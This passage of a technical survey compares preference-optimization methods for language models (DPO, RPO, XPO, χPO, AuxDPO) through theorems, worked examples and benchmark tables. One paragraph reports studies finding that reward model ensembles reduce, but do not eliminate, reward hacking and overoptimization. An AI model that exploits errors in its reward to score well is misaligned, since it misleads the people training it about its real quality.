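Liu and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall in true reward, relative to any policy that the data cover, shrinks in proportion to 1/√N with N comparisons. They define coverage using rewards instead of probabilities, by how far a reward that predicts the gaps in the data well can still be wrong about the gap between the comparison policy and the baseline. The bound also contains a factor of (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 14 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5. The theorem sets β to 1/√N, or 0.004 for 60,000 comparisons, far below the 0.05 that Song and colleagues used for summarization. Cen and colleagues obtain the same rate for rewards that are linear in known features.

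Liu and colleagues repeated the training of two public 7-billion-parameter chat models, one built on Mistral and one on Gemma, with and without the supervised term, keeping everything else the same.

| Measure | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 21.15% | 23.28% |
| Mistral: MT-Bench | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Gemma: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 15.36% | 15.51% |
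| Gemma: MT-Bench | 7.69 | 7.92 |

In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, RPO beat DPO 56% of the time with Mistral and 54% with Gemma. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, so its standard error is about four points and neither result clearly differs from a tie. RPO's clearest effect was on the training data, where preferred responses kept a notably higher log-probability than under DPO.

Cen and colleagues tested the pessimistic version on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by pairing each correct answer with each of the three wrong ones. They trained two Llama 2 chat models and Flan-T5-XL. DPO's accuracy dropped sharply after about 1,000 training steps and kept falling, while VPO's held steady and finished above both DPO's and IPO's. This is better evidence for pessimism than the chat scores, because the failure that pessimism is meant to prevent occurred under DPO.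 But the task is narrow, since each question has a correct answer and the labels contain no disagreement.

### Reversing the sign to explore

With a minus sign in front of α, the same derivation gives

L_DPO(π) + αβ E_base[ log π(y|x) ]

This loss lowers the probability of the baseline's responses, which moves the policy toward new ones. It makes sense only in online training, where labelers can then judge the new responses.

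Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that online DPO without such a term can get stuck. Their example has only two responses, and the better one is so rare under the reference policy that, with constant probability, every policy in the first ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the optimum. With β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

In each round, their method, XPO, draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy and asks for a label. It then minimizes the loss above on all the data so far, using the reference policy's responses in the exploration term. Xie and colleagues report that drawing both responses from the current policy can fail to explore when β is small, even if the reference policy covers everything well.

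XPO needs on the order of C log|Π|/ε² comparisons to come within ε of the optimum, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and C measures coverage by the best possible sampling distribution, not by the reference policy. In the two-response case, C is at most 2, however rare the better response is. Cen and colleagues also prove a bound for their optimistic version, but as Xie and colleagues point out, it grows exponentially with 1/β, so it doesn't establish an advantage over online DPO in the case where exploration matters most.

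XPO's guarantee assumes that the policy class contains the closed-form optimum and that every log-ratio stays within a fixed bound. Without the bound, the exploratory loss has no minimum when the data compare only A and B, because it falls without limit as C's probability approaches 0 or 1. Both extremes make the reference policy much worse than the best policy. If rewards are bounded, raising C's reward is more effective than lowering it. Each unit added can widen the gap between the two policies by up to 0.8, while each unit removed can widen it by at most 0.2, because C makes up only 20% of the reference policy's responses. The imbalance is greater for rarer responses, which is desirable in an exploration bonus.

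The theorem also assumes exact minimization of a nonconvex loss, which Xie and colleagues expect to get harder as β shrinks. This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' computational lower bound, discussed in the previous section.

The experiments so far are modest. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds. XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, while iterative DPO scored 27.3% and 24.9. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, XPO scored 76.0 and iterative DPO scored 72.9. But Xie and colleagues warn that chat win rates can vary by three or four points between random seeds, which is more than XPO's lead on either chat benchmark.

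Cen and colleagues likewise ran three online rounds, on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They highlight a length-controlled win rate of 22.5% on AlpacaEval 2, the best of VPO's three rounds. After the last round, VPO had 22.15% and DPO 22.19%. VPO was slightly ahead on MT-Bench, at 7.61 against 7.46. In a separate summarization run with Google's PaLM 2 models, VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's during training but finished higher, and the larger of two exploration weights did better. This pattern is consistent with exploration, which should lower performance early and raise it later.

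### Swapping the minimum and the maximum

The pessimistic derivation contains a step that the optimistic one does not. Pessimism is normally a choice of policy that does well under the worst plausible reward:

max_π min_r { α ( E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E_base[r] ) + ℓ(r) }

The collapse swaps the order, putting the minimization over r outside and the maximization over π inside, because the closed form can solve only an inner maximization over policies. The objective is convex in r and concave in π, so the two orders give the same value if the set of allowed rewards is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The KL penalty makes the best policy for each reward unique, and Liu and colleagues use this to show that the policy from the collapsed problem also solves the original one.

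Cen and colleagues show that, under the same condition, VPO's policy maximizes its worst-case value over the rewards that fit the data to within some margin. This is the standard form of pessimism, except that the margin depends on α and on the policy, and VPO does not require computing it.

Rewards that are linear in known features form a convex set, but the rewards that a fixed neural network architecture can represent generally don't, because representing the average of two networks' outputs usually takes a bigger network.

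Huang and colleagues give an example where training can fail. The reference policy gives a "safe" response half the time, two rare responses with probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons, and a filler response the rest of the time. The reward class contains only two functions. Both assign 1/2 to the safe response and 0 to the filler. One assigns 1 to the first rare response and 0 to the second, and the other does the opposite. In about 13% of datasets neither rare response appears, so both functions fit the data equally well. They also have the same V by symmetry, so the supervised term cannot distinguish them, and training may pick the wrong one.

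Take n = 100 and β = 0.1, and suppose that training does pick the wrong reward.

| Policy | Safe response | Worthless rare response | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.26 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Exact max–min solution | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| χPO, with the same wrong reward | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

DPO with the supervised term ends up worse than the reference policy. The exact max–min policy avoids this because it is optimal for the average of the two rewards, under which each rare response is worth 1/2, no better than the safe one. That average isn't in the class, so it cannot be the solution to the collapsed problem. A convex class would contain the average, and the supervised term would then make it the solution.

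Increasing β doesn't solve the problem, because it limits the damage from a wrong reward but also limits how much the policy improves when the reward is right. Huang and colleagues add a second prompt to the example and prove that for large β the shortfall can still be of order 1/log n, which shrinks far more slowly than 1/√n.

The construction relies on an unlucky dataset, an unlucky tie and a class of only two rewards. It refutes the general guarantee for DPO with a supervised term, but it gives little evidence about how often the term helps in practice. The max–min guarantee of Liu and colleagues still holds for non-convex classes, but no one has a simple loss that computes the max–min policy.

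XPO needs no convexity because an optimistic learner chooses the reward and the policy together to maximize the same quantity, and the order of two maximizations never matters. Huang and colleagues find this surprising because XPO's loss differs only in a sign, but that sign is what makes the learner optimistic.

### χPO: a stronger penalty

The last row of the table is χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), which Huang and colleagues make cautious through the penalty rather than through the choice of reward. They fit the reward as DPO does, without a supervised term, but use a penalty that makes the policy rely less on the fitted reward.

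Their case for the χ² divergence rests on how errors in the learned reward carry over to a new policy. If the learned reward gaps have a typical error of ε on responses from the reference policy, and the new policy has χ² divergence D from the reference, then the average error on the new policy's responses is at most of order ε√(1 + D). A penalty of βD grows faster than this, so the overestimate minus the penalty never exceeds roughly ε + ε²/β, however far the policy moves. The KL penalty gives no such bound. In the previous section, a policy that produced a response 5% of the time, when the reference produced it one time in a million, had a KL divergence of only 0.5, but its average probability ratio, which is what the χ² divergence measures, is about 2,500.

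The χ² penalty alone breaks the substitution because, as an earlier example showed, its optimal policy can drop some responses altogether. Adding a KL penalty repairs this. With u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the combined penalty averages

f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u

over the reference policy's responses, and its derivative is

f′(u) = u + log u

This falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so the substitution works again. The χPO loss is DPO's with u + log u in place of log u:

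−log σ( β[u_w + log u_w] − β[u_l + log u_l] )

The full method clips the difference inside σ to between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward. The KL term can have any positive weight up to that of the χ² term without changing the guarantee, because it is needed only to keep probabilities above zero.

To find the optimal policy, we solve u + log u = (r − λ)/β for the ratio u, where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The solution is u = W(exp((r − λ)/β)), where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of w ↦ we^w. The ratio grows roughly exponentially with the reward when the reward is low, as under KL, but only about linearly when the reward is high.

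This changes how far a high reward can lift a response. At least one response must have u ≤ 1, because the probabilities under both policies add up to one. Its u + log u is then at most 1, and no other response can exceed it by more than R/β. So

u + log u ≤ 1 + R/β

and hence u ≤ 1 + R/β. Under the KL penalty alone, the limit is exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 11 and about 22,000.

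An earlier example had one response in 10,000 whose learned reward was 10 too high. With β = 1, the KL optimum produced that response 69% of the time, while the χPO optimum for the same reward produces it about 0.09% of the time.

The same cap also limits the probability of rare responses that are good. Suppose the reference policy writes a correct proof once in a billion attempts, with R = 1 and β = 0.1. The KL optimum succeeds about once in 45,000 attempts, while the χPO optimum succeeds at most 11 times in a billion. The χPO optimum is also more conservative in ordinary cases. In the three-response example with β = 1, it gives A, B and C almost equal probabilities of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34, while the KL optimum gives them 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

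### χPO's guarantee and its experiments

Huang and colleagues bound χPO's shortfall using C, the single-policy concentrability of the policy it has to compete with. Ignoring factors that depend on the reward range and the size of the policy class, the shortfall is at most of order

√(C/n) + βC + 1/(βn)

The middle term is the loss from excess caution, and the last is the loss from trusting a wrong reward. The best β reduces the whole expression to √(C/n), but that β depends on C, which is unknown in advance. Setting β proportional to 1/√n does not require knowing C and gives C/√n.

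The guarantee needs no convexity, but several of DPO's assumptions remain. The policy class must contain the optimum, now for the combined penalty. Labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and both responses in each pair must come from the reference policy. The implicit reward gaps of every policy in the class must also stay within a bound V, which caps every probability ratio at about V/β. Huang and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that χPO's optimum satisfies such a cap, so one can discard every policy that breaks it without losing the target. For DPO, the corresponding cap would have to be as large as exp(R/β) to keep DPO's optimum in the class.

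Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, preferences can be cyclic, and the goal may be a policy that no other policy beats. Huang and colleagues prove that no offline method can then rely on coverage of the target policy alone; the data must also cover the strongest opponents. They construct two sets of preferences that no method can tell apart from the same data, so any method must do badly on one of them.

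The summarization experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, with GPT-4o as judge and three random seeds.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

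At DPO's usual setting of one pass with β = 0.05, DPO and χPO perform about equally well. χPO does better when training runs too long or β is too small. With β = 0.005, DPO's performance collapses, while χPO still wins about half its comparisons.

These results support the claim that χPO is more robust. But as with HyPO, the same β meant a stronger overall penalty than in DPO, and χPO's policies stayed much closer to the reference. The experiment therefore shows that a bad choice of settings harms χPO much less than DPO, which is useful when labels for tuning are scarce, but it doesn't show that χPO's best policy is better than DPO's.

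### Caution through separate reward models

Other pessimistic methods bring back the reward model that DPO removed. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train a policy so that its implicit reward gaps match those of an explicit reward model, with a squared loss:

( β h(y,y′) − [ r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ] )²

Here h is again the difference between two log-ratios. The objective is REBEL's regression with a fixed reference policy and existing pairs. It uses the inverted formula in full and gives the policy a finite target, whereas DPO, trained on a single label per pair, can push that difference toward infinity.

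Their pessimistic version replaces the single reward model with a family of them. The policy has to match some member of the family while keeping KL(π_ref ‖ π) small. By the collapse above, this favors the member under which the best policy improves least on the reference. A finite family is not convex, so Huang and colleagues' objection applies here too, and they list this method among those affected. In the experiments, Fisch and colleagues deliberately skewed the training comparisons, for instance by length. Policies distilled from a family of reward models were more robust to the skew than DPO policies. The family could be chosen with this skew in mind, which is easier than guarding against an unknown bias.

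*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) keeps the max–min template but replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus that weights each response by the inverse of its length. The derivation therefore doesn't use the closed-form optimum of the KL problem. It inverts the optimum for the entropy bonus, much as in the earlier derivation of SimPO, and obtains a loss with length-normalized log-probabilities and no reference policy. A supervised term again supplies the pessimism. The method also gradually moves the labels of untrustworthy pairs so that those pairs stop affecting training. The complete method beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard. These gains are much larger than RPO's, but they can't be credited to pessimism because the method also changes the regularizer, the treatment of length and the labels.

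The most direct form of caution is to estimate how uncertain the reward is and subtract the estimate, u(x,y). The closed form handles this easily, and the optimum is proportional to π_ref exp((r − u)/β). Since u is a known term added to the reward, it can also go into a direct loss, as R-DPO's length penalty does:

−log σ( β h(y_w,y_l) + u(x,y_w) − u(x,y_l) )

This version evaluates u only on responses in the dataset, where the reward is least uncertain. DPO's log-ratios have the same weakness. Two-stage RLHF evaluates u on the responses the policy generates, so uncertainty penalties are more natural in reinforcement learning, where they don't need the closed-form optimal policy.

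Estimating u is the harder problem. For rewards that are linear in known features, u can come from a statistical confidence interval, and pessimistic methods built on it have single-policy guarantees. Cen and colleagues regard such intervals as extremely difficult to construct for neural networks, so they penalize value instead. A common substitute is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that optimizing a conservative score from such an ensemble with PPO consistently reduced overoptimization, and that adding a small KL penalty prevented it in their setup. But in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because all the members sometimes made the same mistake. When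 that happens, the members disagree little and the penalty disappears.

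## Theorems on policies that cannot represent the optimum

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the network can represent the closed-form optimum. Without that assumption, DPO and two-stage RLHF can produce different policies even with unlimited data. The proofs use very small examples, so it is less clear how much the difference matters for a network with billions of parameters.

### DPO as a projection

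Each setting of a network's weights gives one policy, and so one implicit reward. A network with d weights can express a set of reward functions with at most d dimensions. The space of all reward functions has one dimension for each pair of prompt and response. A language model has far more possible responses than weights, so nearly all reward functions lie outside the set it can express.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does when the true reward is outside this set. For a given pair of responses, let p⋆ be the share of labelers who prefer the first, and p_θ the share that the policy's implicit reward predicts. If labelers compared the pair n times, its expected contribution to the DPO loss is

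n [ H(p⋆) + KL(p⋆ ‖ p_θ) ]

The entropy H(p⋆) depends only on how divided the labelers are, so training can't change it. DPO therefore minimizes the sum of n KL(p⋆ ‖ p_θ) over all pairs. Geometrically, it projects the true reward onto the set of rewards the network can express.

If the network can represent the true reward, every KL term can reach zero, and how often labelers compared each pair doesn't matter. Otherwise the network must get some pairs wrong, and minimizing the loss favors accuracy on the pairs they compared most often.

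### An example where training lowers the reward

Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with three responses, called good, best and worst, which have rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy is uniform (θ = 0), so its expected reward is 1.

The good response's implicit reward is βθ higher than the worst response's, and the best response's is βθ lower than the worst response's. Labelers prefer both the good and the best response to the worst, but no value of θ can rank both above it. Comparisons of good with worst push θ up, and comparisons that involve the best response push it down.

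Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between good and worst. DPO then fits the reward gap of 1 between them by setting θ = 1/β. With β = 2, θ is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The policy favors the second-best response, and its expected reward falls from 1 to 0.88.

The table gives results for β = 1. The last row shows the policy that maximizes the true reward minus the KL penalty within this one-parameter class.

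| Method and data | θ | Good, best, worst | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, 50 good–worst comparisons and 5 of each other pair | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
| DPO, 10 comparisons of each pair | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO, either dataset | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 1.42 |

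RLHF with an accurate reward model can't produce a policy with lower expected reward than the reference policy. The reference is in the policy class and incurs no penalty, so the policy that maximizes penalized reward must have at least as high an expected reward.

Song and colleagues showed that DPO needs global coverage, and the example shows that global coverage is not sufficient. No policy in the example can make a response more than three times as likely as the reference does, so coverage is excellent, yet DPO still fails.

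However, this failure occurs only when the data is imbalanced. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction only when good–worst comparisons outnumber each of them by more than about 3.6 to 1. Two independent draws from the uniform reference policy would produce all three pairs equally often, and DPO would then improve the policy, as the third row shows.

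More generally, DPO and RLHF give nearly the same policy, even with a badly limited network, when reward gaps are small, both responses in each pair are independent draws from the reference policy, and β is large enough to keep the policy near the reference. For small gaps, KL(p⋆ ‖ p_θ) is about one eighth of the squared error in the gap, so with such pairs DPO minimizes the variance of the reward error under the reference policy. By the formulas of Gopalan and colleagues, RLHF has the same solution when β is this large. The two policies can differ more when other models wrote the pairs or developers selected them, when reward gaps are large, or when β is small.

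### AuxDPO

AuxDPO, the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds variables to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. Near the reference policy, adding a function δ(x,y) to the reward leaves the RLHF solution unchanged if

E_ref[ δ(x,y) ∇ log π_ref(y|x) ] = 0

where the gradient is with respect to the network's weights. Under this condition, no small change in the weights earns more of δ on average.

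In the example, the gradient is 1 for good, −1 for best and 0 for worst, so δ must be equal for good and best. The true rewards then split into two parts:

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0)

The policy can express the first part, and δ accounts for the second. Together they fit every reward gap exactly, so the solution no longer depends on how many times each pair is compared. It is θ = −1/(2β), which is −0.5 for β = 1.

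The table shows that this is only halfway to the RLHF optimum. The guarantee for AuxDPO relies on a large β. In this example, it becomes accurate at around β = 10, where AuxDPO gives −0.050 and RLHF gives −0.053.

For a language model, AuxDPO learns one offset δ for each response in the dataset and minimizes

−log σ( β h(y_w,y_l) + δ_w − δ_l ) + λ ‖ average of δ ∇ log π_ref ‖²

where h is again the difference between the two log-ratios. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 questions with ten answer choices each. In one setting they trained on UltraFeedback, and in the other on 80% of the MMLU-Pro questions.

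| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPO-Positive | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

These gains are large, but they don't isolate misspecification as the cause. IPO and DPO-Positive don't correct for misspecification, and both fail on the lopsided data in the three-response example. Yet with UltraFeedback, DPO-Positive alone achieves almost half of AuxDPO's 12-point advantage over DPO.

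The offsets themselves also pose a problem. Gopalan and colleagues note that a dataset usually has far fewer comparisons than the network has weights. The gradients of the responses in the data are therefore very likely to be linearly independent, in which case only zero offsets satisfy the constraint and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. To avoid this "trivial solution", the implementation enforces the constraint only loosely, one batch at a time, and adds a small bonus for large offsets. The resulting nonzero offsets let the loss fall without any change in the policy, and they may simply act as regularization.

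AuxDPO's lead over DPO was especially clear when training changed only the last layer or a small adapter. This is the best evidence for the misspecification account, because misspecification should be worst when the rest of the network is frozen. AuxDPO is meant to approximate two-stage RLHF, so comparing the two would have been a more direct test, but Gopalan and colleagues did not do this.

### Limits on the policy, the reward model or both

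The case for RLHF above assumes an accurate reward model. Shi and colleagues also consider reward models that can't represent the true reward. They assume unlimited data, with pairs drawn from the reference policy, and compare the methods by true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Can the policy class represent the optimum? | Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Better method |
|---|---|---|
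| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| No | Yes | RLHF, or equal |
| Yes | No | DPO, or equal |
| No | No, but it can represent the same rewards as the policy | Equal |
| No | No, and it can represent more or fewer rewards than the policy | Either |

One example explains the second and third rows. Two responses have reward 1, a third has reward 0, and the reference policy is uniform. The network's features place the bad response halfway between the two good ones, so its log-ratio is always the average of theirs. The policy can make the bad response rarer only by favoring one good response over the other.

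Labelers are indifferent between the good responses, so the DPO loss penalizes a policy for favoring one of them. Its minimum is the reference policy, whatever the value of β. The RLHF objective has no such penalty. With β = 0.1, its best policy gives one of the good responses almost every time and scores 0.89 on that objective, while DPO's policy scores 0.67. With β above 1/3, the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward, and RLHF stays at the reference policy too.

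Now suppose the restriction applies only to the reward model. The reward model gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF returns the reference policy. DPO finds the true optimum, with an objective value of 0.96.

When both the policy class and the reward class are limited, which method wins can depend on whether the reward model's errors happen to help. In one construction, the reward class contains a single function, which wrongly ranks one good response far above the other. This error happens to push RLHF in a useful direction, and RLHF wins by 0.73 to 0.67. In another, a more flexible reward model exaggerates the rewards and RLHF overshoots, but DPO wins by only about five millionths. The theorems show that either method can win, but they don't show that the difference is usually large.

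Fresh samples help in some of these cases by changing the weights in DPO's projection so that the network fits the pairs it actually produces. Shi and colleagues give a numerical example in which the reward model and the policy have the same limits and online DPO beats both RLHF and offline DPO. But in another example, where only the policy is limited, online DPO ends at the same poor policy as offline DPO, even with a sampler designed to make online DPO's gradient approximate that of the RLHF objective. The approximation is good only when the implicit reward gaps are close to the true ones, which a limited policy may be unable to achieve.

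It isn't clear which row describes real training. Shi and colleagues note that OpenAI's InstructGPT project used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, which suggests that the reward model is the weaker part. But they also argue that the policy's task is harder, for the reasons given earlier. A later section covers their experiments and the related hypothesis of Swamy and colleagues that rewards are simpler to learn than good policies.

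### Differences in sample efficiency

A gap can also arise when both models can represent the truth. In the sparse task described earlier, where only k of d features matter for the first token, DPO still needs more data.

The size of this advantage depends on how one fits the reward model. For a computationally efficient method, Shi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of order √((k log d)/n), which shrinks more slowly with n than DPO's lower bound of order d/n. Ignoring constants, with d = 1,000 and k = 10, the reward model's bound is smaller than DPO's only below about 14,500 comparisons. Their bound for the quality of the final policy has a fourth root instead of a square root, which lowers that threshold to about 2,400. The proof therefore establishes an advantage only when data are scarce.

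Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had earlier compared the methods for rewards that are linear in d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalization. When both classes contain the truth, the errors due to limited data are of order

√(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO

When the reward and the policy each have 1,000 features and β = 0.1, RLHF has a smaller error than DPO below 100,000 comparisons and a larger one above that. At 10,000 comparisons, RLHF's error is 0.32 and DPO's is 1. At a million, RLHF's is 0.03 and DPO's is 0.01. RLHF also needs fewer comparisons than DPO if the reward has fewer features than the policy.

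Nika and colleagues measure true reward without the KL penalty, so both methods also lose some reward by staying near the reference policy. RLHF can reduce this loss by lowering β, but lowering β increases DPO's error. Choosing β to balance these two effects gives DPO an error of order √(d_P/n), the same rate as RLHF.

They also consider a true reward that differs from the best linear fit by up to ε. RLHF then has an extra error of up to 2ε that more data can't remove. For DPO, they replace this with a term of order

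β KL(π_θ⋆ ‖ π⋆)

where π_θ⋆ is the best policy in the class, and they conclude that lowering β as the data grow makes it vanish. But their setting assumes that the policy class contains the optimum. It is therefore the third row of the table above, where DPO has the advantage, and does not show how DPO copes with a limited policy.

Lowering β may not help if the policy class cannot represent π⋆. By the identity in the first section, β KL(π ‖ π⋆) equals the gap between the best penalized reward and the one π achieves. As β approaches zero, π⋆ concentrates on the highest-reward responses, and for any fixed policy the gap approaches the difference between the maximum reward and the policy's expected reward. The gap vanishes only if the class contains policies that also concentrate on those responses as β falls.

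### Preferences that don't follow the logistic curve

So far labelers have followed the Bradley–Terry model, and any misspecification has come from the networks. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, keeps the assumption that the policy class contains the optimum and drops the logistic function. Labelers prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

Φ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) )

where Φ is an unknown increasing function. The closed form still applies, because it depends on the reward and not on how labelers respond to it. Substituting it gives Φ(β h(y₁,y₂)), so the log-ratios still determine the preferences, through a curve that the method has to learn.

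Comparisons can't determine the scale of the rewards in this model, because doubling every reward and stretching Φ to match leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Kallus therefore fixes a limit on the KL divergence instead of β. After learning the log-ratios up to scale, one chooses the β that makes the KL divergence on a sample of prompts equal to this limit.

Kallus proposes three ways to learn the log-ratios. One fits the best increasing curve for each candidate policy, and another estimates the curve by regression. The third avoids the curve by comparing one pair of responses with another, since the pair with the larger difference in log-ratios should be the one whose first response wins more often. A practical version of the third method resembles DPO, with the sum of two pairs' margins inside the logistic function:

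−log σ( h(y_w,y_l) + h(y′_w,y′_l) )

In simulations with ten possible responses and 1,000 comparisons, all the methods did well when the true curve was logistic. DPO got worse as the curve became less logistic, and the regression method did best throughout. An experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, gave results consistent with this, but it had only four runs and used a reward model in place of human labelers.

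If the policy class does not contain the optimum, the theorems do not apply. Kallus expects each method to find its own best fit to the preferences, and these fits need not agree or be close to the optimal policy.

An unknown curve creates a problem for DPO that a larger network can't solve. Kallus's simulations use the average of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions. With the largest shift, and three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, labelers prefer each response to the one just below it 56% of the time, and the top response to the bottom one 94% of the time. The log-odds are 0.24 for each adjacent pair and 2.76 for the top and bottom pair. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds for the top and bottom pair would have to be the sum of the other two, 0.48. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts 68% for the adjacent pairs and 82% for the top and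 bottom pair.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences are from any Bradley–Terry model. Let f(y,y′) be the log-odds of preferring y to y′. For three responses, compute

f(y₁,y₂) + f(y₂,y₃) + f(y₃,y₁)

The triangle-curl is the square of this sum, averaged over random triples of responses. It is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Preferences can have a positive triangle-curl without being cyclic, as in the example just given.

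Wills and colleagues then prove an upper bound on the gap between DPO's loss and the lowest loss that any predictor could reach. The bound is the sum of a term for the network's limited capacity and 1/24 of the triangle-curl, plus a third term when the dataset is finite. A larger network reduces the capacity term but can increase the third. The triangle-curl does not depend on the network. They also prove a lower bound on the gap, proportional to the triangle-curl, for cases where the preference probabilities and the model's predictions stay away from 0 and 1.

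In the cycle used in earlier sections, where each response beats the next two thirds of the time, the triangle-curl is 0.96 under uniform sampling. The upper bound on the excess loss is therefore 0.040 for a network of unlimited capacity, close to the actual value of 0.038.

However, a low loss does not guarantee a good policy. Wills and colleagues connect a low loss to how often training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other response, but they caution that this relative probability can rise while both probabilities fall.

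### Are large networks expressive enough?

Defenders of DPO can reply that Gopalan and colleagues' example has one parameter, while a language model has billions and can come close to almost any policy. Coming close is enough, because a policy whose implicit reward gaps are all within ε of the true gaps has a penalized reward within ε of the maximum.

The theorem of Wills and colleagues seems to support this reply, since the capacity term vanishes as the network grows. But it can vanish very slowly. For a network with L layers of width N and inputs of dimension d, the term is of order

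(1/(L²N²))^(2/d)

for the smoothest reward functions the theorem considers. With d = 1,000, 100 layers and a width of 10,000, this is still 0.95, ignoring constants. It is a worst-case bound and real rewards may be much easier to fit, but the theorem doesn't establish that they are.

The theorem also assumes policies of the form π_ref exp(score/β)/Z, with the partition function Z computed exactly. This gives them an advantage over language models, because the network only has to learn a score for finished responses, while a language model has to produce correct probabilities one token at a time.

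Suppose a prompt contains a logical formula, and the response assigns true or false to each variable in turn. The reward is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula, and the reference policy guesses at random. A reward model only has to check the finished assignment. The optimal policy's probability for the first value depends on how many satisfying assignments begin with true and how many with false, and counting them is much harder than checking one. A network can therefore be large enough to represent the reward but too small to represent the optimal policy.

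A better defense of DPO is that networks have many more weights than real datasets have comparisons, so small changes to the weights can usually produce any implicit rewards on the responses in the data. The network can then fit one training pair without fitting another worse, and the counts no longer matter in the way Gopalan and colleagues describe. The same linear independence leaves AuxDPO with nothing to correct on those pairs, but no correction is needed there. The network's behavior on other responses depends on how it generalizes, which the projection theorem does not describe.

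This argument is strongest when developers train all the weights of a large model. It is weaker for small adapters and mostly frozen networks, where the trained weights may not outnumber the comparisons by much and AuxDPO had a clear lead. It doesn't apply when the preferences have a positive triangle-curl, because a single reward per response can't reproduce them, however large the network is.

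## Where the loss has its minimum and where training goes

A network flexible enough to fit every training pair avoids most misspecification errors, but on a finite dataset the minimum of the DPO loss is still usually not the closed-form optimum, and some minimizers are very bad policies. Gradient training may also lower the probability of the responses that labelers preferred as it moves toward a minimum.

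### When all the labels for a pair agree

If everyone prefers y to y′, the Bradley–Terry model can match this only with an infinite reward gap, and the closed form then gives y′ zero probability whatever β is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences approach unanimity. This happens because the reward gap is the log-odds of the preference. Raising a preference from 50% to 73% adds 1 to the gap, as does raising it from 99% to 99.6%.

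The labels for a pair are often unanimous even though people's preferences seldom are. If 80% of people prefer y, three labelers will all agree about half the time. A single label is always unanimous, and Hu, He and Wipf (2024) point out in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that some public datasets have only one label per pair. They show that on such data, the minimizers of the DPO loss and its f-divergence versions don't depend on the reference policy.

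A network flexible enough to protect DPO from misspecification can also fit each preference label separately, even though all pairs share the same weights. Sharing weights would help if it forced the network to treat similar pairs alike, because the labels on similar pairs often disagree and the network could not then fit them all.

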